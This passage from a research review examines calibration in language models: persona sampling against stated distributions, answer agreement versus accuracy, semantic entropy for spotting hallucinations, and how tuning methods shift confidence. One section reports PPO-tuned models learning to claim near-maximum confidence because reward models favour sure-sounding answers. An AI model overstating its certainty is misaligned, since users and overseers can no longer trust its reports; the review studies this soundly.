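Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA, which is based on Pew Research Center surveys. They wrote 100 personas, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked every persona every question. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46. When they instead asked for the percentages in a single request, without personas, the distance was 0.22.

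In a separate test with 50 calls for each combination of persona and question, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. Each persona stands for everyone who shares six traits, and those people disagree, so its answers should vary, even though a single real person might always answer the same way. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question didn't help; the distance was 0.48.

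A survey is a less clean test than a coin, because a model may not know what the population thinks. Jang and colleagues checked whether this could explain the result. On the 25 questions where the model's description was least accurate, persona sampling still had the larger error, 0.49 against 0.34. Across all the questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between the methods, although the model may have seen some of Pew's published results in training.

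Varying the prompt recovered part of the missing spread. Shuffling the answer options, rewording the question and moving the persona description reduced the distance for persona sampling from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in Pew's data, so the added variation wasn't just noise. But it also means that an apparently firm answer can depend on the order of the options.

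*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already found that models describe opinions better than they simulate them. It tested five tuned models on political questions, questions from international surveys and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. GPT-4's average distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers and 0.550 when its next-token probabilities were used. Guessing that all the options were equally popular gave 0.363, so GPT-4's next-token probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no information about the group.

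Rescaling GPT-4's probabilities with a temperature reduced their distance from 0.550 to 0.273, which means they contained useful information about the less popular answers. The same correction barely helped Llama-3-70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469. So an analyst can sometimes correct excessive concentration, given the model's probabilities and known results to fit the correction to. On the two sets of questions that people also attempted, GPT-4's stated percentages were somewhat more accurate than people's estimates, with a distance of 0.204 compared with 0.250. Meister and colleagues regard people's accuracy as a weak standard, because people are poor judges of what other groups think.

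Stated percentages can also score well for the wrong reason. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three open models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The models' stated distributions were flatter than the human ones, and their next-token probabilities were much more concentrated. One model's stated distribution matched Mongolia better than almost any other country, probably because Mongolian opinion is close to evenly divided on these questions. The two methods identified the most popular answer about equally well, so stated distributions did better mainly because of their spread.

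The distribution a model states doesn't reliably describe its own behaviour either. In the same study, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's most likely answer on 37% of questions. A model's accurate description of a population is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer when it plays a member of it.

*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning improved the match to human answers on survey questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum. We would expect this pattern if tuning concentrates probability on a single answer, because that is close to the human distribution when nearly everyone gives that answer.

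*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it, but that models trained on records of human behaviour were better at sampling. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's responses and last at stating how those responses were distributed. Training can evidently narrow the gap or even reverse it.

### Why poor sampling doesn't prove overconfidence about facts

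A model that returns 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number might still be well calibrated about capital cities, because sampling with requested probabilities is a separate ability from matching confidence to accuracy. Jang and colleagues explicitly exclude factual recall from their conclusions.

Suppose a tuned model always answers "heads" when asked to toss a fair coin, and gives the same answer in 90% of samples on each of 1,000 factual questions. If 900 of those common answers are right, the model is calibrated on the facts but gives heads 50 percentage points too often. If only 600 are right, it is overconfident about the facts by 30 points, but its coin tosses would be the same. A model could also learn to toss coins with the right probabilities and remain overconfident about history.

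The coin experiment shows that tuning can concentrate answers even when there is no knowledge to gain, so it is a useful control alongside factual questions. Subtracting its 50 points from the model's confidence elsewhere would be a mistake, because the effect varied widely between targets even within these experiments and went in the opposite direction for Llama's 70/30 choice.

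## Tests of answer frequency against accuracy in released models

Researchers can't tell from coin tosses whether a model is overconfident about facts, so they also ask it factual and mathematical questions many times each. They then compare the share of responses that give the most common answer with how often such answers are right. Most of these tests use models that companies have already released, which makes it easy to compare many models but gives researchers no control over the training.

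In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), Cole, Zhang and colleagues ran an early version of the test on PaLM, a base model from Google. They drew ten samples per question and measured the share that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, this share differed from the accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the probability that PaLM gave to the exact wording of its answer. However, they drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates agreement.

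Ambiguous questions complicate the test, and earlier annotators had judged more than half the questions in a set of real Google searches to be under-specified. Cole and colleagues therefore first tested PaLM on the clear questions alone, where the average error was 10 points. They also tried to predict from the model's output which questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

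### SimpleQA and o1-preview

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the test to tuned models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A question entered the set only if two people independently reached the same answer, and the researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. To measure calibration, they asked the models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and grouped answers whose text matched.

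In every model, the more common an answer was, the more often it was right. For o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, the frequency of the top answer was roughly equal to its accuracy. GPT-4o and the smaller models o1-mini and GPT-4o mini were less well calibrated. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, all of the models gave figures higher than their actual accuracy.

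The tuned model o1-preview is a counterexample to the claim that tuning always destroys calibration. Tuning may still have made its calibration worse, but Wei and colleagues had no base version to compare it with. They also grouped answers by matching text, which may have made the model look better calibrated. Text matching treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, which lowers the top answer's share and can hide some overconfidence.

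The choice of questions has the opposite effect and can make models look overconfident. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer 90% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 90 of them. If the questions are filtered using four samples from this model, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, when the top answer is right, and nearly 100% when it is wrong. About 31 of the 90 questions with a right top answer would be kept, along with all ten with a wrong one. The top answer would then be right on only 76% of the remaining questions, so the model would look 14 points overconfident despite being calibrated. The effect should be strongest for close relatives of GPT-4, such as GPT-4o.

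### Base and tuned models on the same questions

Nakkiran and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two factual question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and put five worked examples in every prompt. Depending on the examples, the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning.

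Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered without reasoning, and it made little difference whether the answer was a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated. They answered far fewer questions correctly than the larger models, but their answers also varied more. These results fit the predictions that Nakkiran and colleagues had derived from their theorem about log loss.

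Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. A model that gives the same answer in every sample has 100% confidence, so it is overconfident by 90 points if it is right on 10% of questions, but by only 5 points if it is right on 95%. A tuned model can therefore look much worse calibrated on SimpleQA than on easy trivia, even if its samples agree equally often on both. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between the overconfident models' accuracy and their calibration error.

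Among the three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version with DPO on top was much worse. The theory predicts this pattern, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss and DPO doesn't. But in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning made OLMo-2 worse at drawing from stated odds, so it may damage that ability without damaging calibration.

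Nakkiran and colleagues have broadened the wording of their main claim. They blamed instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning in the November 2025 abstract, but "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the ICLR abstract. The broader wording fits the evidence better, since most released models went through several kinds of tuning and DPO has no reinforcement-learning loop.

The researchers also tested their explanation that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. They trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to make this prediction on GSM8K, once for each style of answer. Where the predictions were poor, the calibration error also tended to be large. Most of these cases involved reasoning, and another was the smallest model answering in sentences. This is modest support, because there were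 only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, all from one model family and one set of problems.

### When reasoning spreads the answers too widely

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 5% chance of making an error at each, about 60% of its attempts will be correct (0.95¹⁰). The errors occur at different steps and lead to different wrong answers, so in 50 samples the right answer might appear 30 times and no wrong answer more than three or four times. If most problems are like this, the most common answer makes up about 60% of samples but is right almost every time.

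Nakkiran and colleagues found that the top answer on GSM8K often had only a weak plurality but was almost always correct. When the correct answer has a 60% share of the samples, a single attempt has a 60% chance of being right. The share is therefore a good estimate of how reliable one attempt is, but a poor estimate of how reliable the majority vote is.

The vote becomes unreliable when a model repeats the same error, such as misreading a problem, in most of its attempts, because the most common answer is then wrong. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems. Reasoning adds variation that has little to do with whether the most common answer is right, tuning removes variation, and the two effects can partly cancel. This might partly explain why o1-preview looked calibrated, although Wei and colleagues didn't test for it.

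### Newer tests with GPT-4.1 and Claude

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) repeated the test with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from three tuned OpenAI models. The participants sampled each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding then ran a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives the GPQA results.

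| Model | Average share of top answer | Top answer right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 79% | 58% | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 58% | 36 points |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than those of its smaller versions did, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. On AIME, its most common answer made up 46% of samples on average and was right 17% of the time. The course participants hadn't recorded which versions of the models they used, so Ding reran part of the comparison with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), and both models were right on 48% of questions.

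Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason improved its calibration, whereas reasoning had worsened the calibration of base models. GPT-4.1 mini had been overconfident, with its samples agreeing more often than they were correct. Reasoning raised its accuracy but hardly changed the agreement between samples, so the gap narrowed.

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that not every reasoning model is as well calibrated as o1-preview. But it is based on only 48 questions with ten samples each, and Ding couldn't set the temperature. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. On six of the 46 questions that GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models shared, all four models disagreed with the official key, and on one of these they all chose D although the key listed B. If the models were right on all six, their accuracy would rise by 13 points, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 would each still have a large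 difference between answer frequency and accuracy.

In a second check, Ding shuffled the four options and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which is another reason for caution. Ding interprets the fall as a sign that the model is sensitive to position, and it did choose D unusually rarely. But the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle, so a bias against D shouldn't lower the average accuracy. Memorised answers or a mistake in relabelling the options could explain the fall, and with only 48 questions, chance could account for part of it.

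GPT-4.1 mini also gave the same majority answer in every order of the options on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Fifty samples with the options in one order can therefore be nearly unanimous even though another order would have produced a different majority answer.

### Variation as a warning of errors

An overconfident model's samples can still help identify its mistakes. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on half the questions, and makes up 95% of the samples when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. The model is badly overconfident, but flagging every answer with a share below 90% would catch all its errors.

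Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, to detect confabulations. They define these as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C in some samples but name G12D in others.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" used tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral in its main test, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions from Google searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Averaged over the tasks, it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 at telling right answers from wrong ones in every model family and size, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer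 was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.69. So tuning hadn't removed the link between variation and error in these models. The score doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the answers rank and would stay the same if every entropy were halved.

To test entropy on longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The questions were needed because, if GPT-4 only regenerated the next sentence of a biography, one sample might describe the person's family and another their career, and the entropy would measure the choice of topic. Entropy over the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

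Entropy can't flag an answer that is wrong every time. Tan and colleagues report low scores for entropy on such errors, but this result follows partly from how the errors are defined. They were selected because they don't vary, so they have almost no entropy. Some right answers vary a little, so entropy rates them as more likely to be wrong than these errors.

The results for other detectors are more informative because those detectors don't count samples. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on errors that varied across samples, but between 0.75 and 0.86 on consistent errors. So the model's internal state also separates consistent errors from right answers less clearly than it separates varied ones. When the researchers had another model read the answer and added that model's activations, the scores on consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

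A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases. Ding calculates that each model's preferences for particular letters would alone produce a match in 31% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.7, the match rate was 6 out of 12, which could be chance. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models, but their questions had no list of options, so there were many more ways to be wrong.

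### How often a tuned model gives only one answer

If all the samples for a question fall into one group, entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) calls this pattern response homogenisation and measures how often it happens. In the main test, a tuned version of Qwen3-14B answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 40 tokens per answer.

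| Rule for putting two answers in one group | Questions | Share with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Similar numerical representations of meaning (embeddings) | 790 | 79% |
| Many letter pairs in common | 790 | 40% |
| Many letter pairs in common | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Each answer implies the other | First 200 | 6% to 9% |

On the 40% of questions with a single group, entropy scored exactly 0.500 at detecting errors, because a detector that gives every answer the same value can't rank them. Average token entropy, which requires only one answer, scored 0.603 on the same questions.

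How often the problem occurs is much less certain than the arithmetic. Liu treats the letter-pair rule as the conservative choice, but it can merge answers that contradict each other. It groups two answers if at least 40% of the distinct letter pairs found in either one appear in both. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" share 74% of their pairs, so the rule would count them as one answer. On the same 200 questions, the two-way implication rule of Farquhar and colleagues put all the answers to a question in one group far less often, but it can separate answers that mean the same thing, as the example of BSkyB's launch date showed.

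Liu's check on the letter-pair threshold is inconclusive because the reported results are impossible under the rule as Liu defines it. A higher threshold demands more similarity, so fewer questions should have all their answers in a single group, but the reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The share also depends on the length limit. On 50 questions, the share under the letter-pair rule fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with 200, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording.

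The comparison between base and tuned models is more reliable because both used the same grouping rule. All ten sampled answers fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Some of the difference may be stylistic, since base models phrase their answers less uniformly. The effect was much smaller in other tuned models, with a single group for 5.5% of questions in Llama-3.2-3B and 1% in Mistral-7B.

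Liu also followed two sets of models through their training. In Zephyr, which is built on Mistral-7B, the share with a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so supervised fine-tuning reduced it about as much as DPO did, although Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse. In Tülu 3, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of groups fell from 9.5 to 9.0 with supervised fine-tuning and then recovered to 9.3 after DPO and RLVR. How a developer carries out the training therefore seems to matter at least as much as which method it uses.

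Overconfidence also depends on how often the repeated answer is right, so none of these figures measures it. A model whose answers vary a lot can still be overconfident, for example if its most frequent answer makes up 60% of its samples but is right only 30% of the time.

### Why released models can't isolate the cause

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because it measures the developer's whole procedure. Zephyr's DPO stage changed the objective from log loss to preferences, but it also changed the data to about 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model may have become overconfident because of the objective or because of how the preferred responses were written. If those responses state doubtful facts firmly and always in the same way, further training on them with log loss might also narrow the range of answers.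 Tülu 3 adds RLVR and a different mix of data, so its better result can't be attributed to any single change.

Nakkiran and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently. Both got the same five examples, but the tuned models also got formatting instructions. Companies rarely publish everything they trained on, so a tuned model may have seen GSM8K problems with their solutions. Its confidence on those problems would then be justified but would reveal little about its confidence on new ones.

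Tuning can raise a model's accuracy but raise its confidence by more, so a larger calibration error doesn't mean that the model knows less. To find out whether the training objective caused the overconfidence, researchers need to train copies of one model on the same data with different objectives.

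## Experiments that change the training and measure confidence before and after

The first before-and-after comparisons came from companies that could test their own models at both stages. Later, researchers trained copies of open models, which let them change the objective while keeping the data the same. These studies define confidence in several ways, and a model can be overconfident by one definition but not another.

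### Token probabilities before and after tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. The largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated. Models tuned with RLHF appeared badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three sets of questions.

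This correction pulls every probability towards an even split. With two options, 99% becomes 86% and 70% becomes 58%. The top option stays on top, so accuracy doesn't change. The tuned models therefore still had most of the information needed for calibrated probabilities, but the probabilities they gave were too extreme.

Reward training can produce this kind of exaggeration. Suppose a calibrated base model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability *q* slightly above 50%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The answers' average rewards then differ by 2*q* − 1, which is about half the log odds. Under the formula for the optimum, tuning multiplies the log odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), or 2.5 if β is one third. The factor is smaller when the base model favors one answer more strongly, so a single temperature can't undo the change exactly. This explanation is only rough, because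 RLHF rewards predicted ratings rather than correctness. Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) made a similar comparison on part of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects, again using the probabilities of the options. The base model's reliability curve lay almost on the diagonal, with a calibration error of 0.007. After tuning, the error rose to 0.074. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so a gain in knowledge is unlikely to explain the change in the tuned model's probabilities.

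Neither company separated the stages of tuning, but *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did so with LLaMA-7B. It measured token probabilities on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, generally increased the calibration error, and longer training usually increased it further. Adding RLHF made no significant difference. Accuracy stayed roughly level, so there was little to justify more confidence.

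The damage was worst with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and milder with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. On MMLU, the first pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but later passes made it worse. This fits the theory about log loss, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, because responses to general requests don't much resemble an exam.

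However, the comparison may have understated the damage from RLHF. Zhu and colleagues ran it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. LoRA had kept the damage small in their instruction-tuning runs, so it may have done the same during RLHF. RLHF also started from a model that instruction tuning had already made worse. In the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, most of the damage came with DPO instead.

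More recent models show larger changes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, again using the probabilities of the answer letters. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Brier loss also rose in all six pairs, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence.

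They also tested whether the increase in error came from the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The figures above are for tuned models without the template. Adding it increased the error by another 2.7 points, less than a fifth of the total increase. With the template, the smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.42, about what it would have if it were certain of every answer.

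### One model trained with different objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. The data covered seven benchmarks. On the four with a fixed list of answers, confidence was the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the listed answers. On the other three, the model answered freely and the researchers then asked it whether its answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". Both measures use token probabilities rather than repeated sampling.

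Besides calibration error, they report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The invented model with 1,000 questions has an AUROC of 0.62, and recalibration wouldn't change it because the confidence levels would stay in the same order.

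| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training removed about four fifths of the calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GRPO and DPO also reduced the calibration error, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, which measures that separation, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". In the main text, they attribute the smaller errors under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change.

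This experiment had little chance of detecting new overconfidence, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. On the four benchmarks with fixed answers, it was right 82% of the time and had an average calibration error of 0.165. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was already about 98% and could rise by less than 2 points, while GRPO raised accuracy on these benchmarks by 3.6 points. The results are better evidence about how to repair overconfidence than about what causes it.

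The repair was also more direct than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model practised judging answers on the same kinds of problem it was later tested on. For the open-ended benchmarks, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, but accuracy fell to 83.1% when they used the solutions supplied with GSM8K instead.

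Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful. In one test on trivia questions, software looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the repaired model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

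In July 2026, Li, Du and colleagues published a similar comparison for mathematical reasoning, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of problems. The first copy learned by supervised training on a larger model's correct solutions, and the second by GRPO, with rewards for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes a solution and the larger one supplies target probabilities for each token.

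They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, first at the first token, before any reasoning, and then as an average over each finished solution. The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates problems that a majority vote solves from those it doesn't, and the last column gives results for a vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions.

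| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was misleading. Between a problem it could solve and one it couldn't, confidence was higher on the one it could solve only 32% of the time. Treating low confidence as the sign of an easy problem would give an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the table, but an analyst would need problems with known answers to discover that the signal was reversed. The first token also reflects how the model tends to begin a solution, so high confidence there doesn't mean the model is sure of an answer.

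Once the reasoning was finished, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the most useful for choosing answers. Voting among its most confident solutions raised accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy by 5 points or more after supervised training or distillation. About half of the average gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Li and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning model's confidence became informative only after it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence was useful early in a solution, but later on, higher confidence could go with wrong answers.

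Accuracy rose in all three copies, but these tests don't show whether confidence rose more than accuracy did, because they measure only how well confidence ranks problems and solutions.

### Less spread at the same accuracy

Another way to test the effect of training is to change how strongly it concentrates the model's probabilities. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and added a term to the objective:

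GRPO objective + α × average token entropy.

A positive α rewards the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out, and a negative one rewards it for concentrating them. The experiments used α values of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and measured confidence as the average log probability per token, separately for right and wrong solutions.

Before training, correct solutions generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. A negative α made both changes larger, and a positive α made them smaller. Of the four runs, those that lost more entropy also became more overconfident and miscalibrated. But the researchers judged miscalibration from these log probabilities rather than by measuring calibration error. Some increase in confidence was justified, since GRPO more than doubled the model's accuracy.

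Other runs in the same study are more revealing because their accuracies were nearly equal. In some, the researchers varied GRPO's limits on how far a batch of attempts can raise or lower a token's probability. In another, they adjusted α during training to keep entropy near its original level. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Accuracy of one attempt | Problems solved at least once | Token entropy |
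|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 68.4% | not given |
| GRPO, larger decreases allowed | 43.9% | 67.8% | 0.016 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| GRPO, entropy kept up | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
| GRPO, larger increases allowed | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |

Allowing larger decreases led to almost the same accuracy as allowing larger increases, but the entropy differed by a factor of 34. Accuracy can't explain this difference, so the settings of the training algorithm must have had a large effect on entropy. Keeping the entropy up didn't reduce accuracy, so the fall in entropy under ordinary GRPO wasn't needed for the improvement in accuracy.

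Token entropy includes variation in wording and method, so it doesn't directly measure agreement between answers. The share of problems solved at least once is a closer measure. When larger decreases were allowed, the model was right just as often per attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts was 6 points lower. Its correct answers were therefore concentrated on fewer problems. The table doesn't show whether the model repeated one wrong answer on the problems it never solved, as overconfidence would require, or gave many different ones.

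Jin and colleagues traced the loss of entropy mainly to tokens from attempts with above-average rewards. Entropy was 0.015 after training only on these tokens and 0.884 after training only on tokens from below-average attempts, again with similar accuracy (42.3% and 42.7%). This fits Sinha and colleagues' theory that rewards strengthen the answers a model already favours.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, also links the fall in entropy to high rewards. He trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on general requests, using a reward model's scores, and measured the entropy of the first token of each response, which fell with every pass through the data. He then divided the data by reward and trained for one pass. The average entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward data and 2.44 for the low-reward data. He concludes that high-reward samples cause most of the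 fall.

Justified confidence would produce the same pattern, because a model should be more certain where it does well. The high-reward requests may also have had lower entropy before training, but the write-up gives no starting figures for the two groups. And a high score from a reward model doesn't mean that a response is correct, so this experiment can't show whether accuracy rose along with confidence.

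Tomihari does propose a mechanism that could make a model more certain on requests where it had learned nothing. A language model represents each context as a list of numbers, and these lists tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. In Pythia-2.8B, their average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. He proves that when these similarities are never negative, one part of each update raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context, not just the one where it was rewarded. The proof covers only this part of the update, and the rest can distinguish between contexts.

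### Reward models that favour confident wording

The confidence a model states can also rise because raters prefer responses that sound sure, or because reward models trained on their judgments score such responses higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each existing response and attached a random confidence score to each, from 0 to 3 on one copy and from 7 to 10 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that raters had originally rejected.

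Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 10. They write that PPO made calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning, but their figures are mixed. For Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. When Mistral-7B answered without reasoning, its error rose on five of six datasets, but by less than 2 points each time.

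The effect of the reward model's preference is clearer in a second PPO run, in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. The table gives Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning. The average stated confidence is accuracy plus calibration error, which assumes that the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

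| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| After PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |

Ordinary PPO raised accuracy by more than it raised stated confidence. When the reward model could also reward the confidence scores, the language model learned to give the maximum score almost every time. The AUROC fell from 0.58 after ordinary PPO to 0.51, so the language model's stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. Correcting the reward model's preference for high confidence before training reduced the calibration error to 0.121 at almost the same accuracy, which is good evidence that this preference caused the overconfidence.

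This explanation applies to what a model writes about its confidence. A model that always claims to be certain could still give different answers when asked again, so the result doesn't explain why repeated answers agree more after tuning.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Tuned models also express more confidence in an answer if it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six tuned models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's previous message or in the user's. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, as a stated percentage, and as a phrase chosen on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

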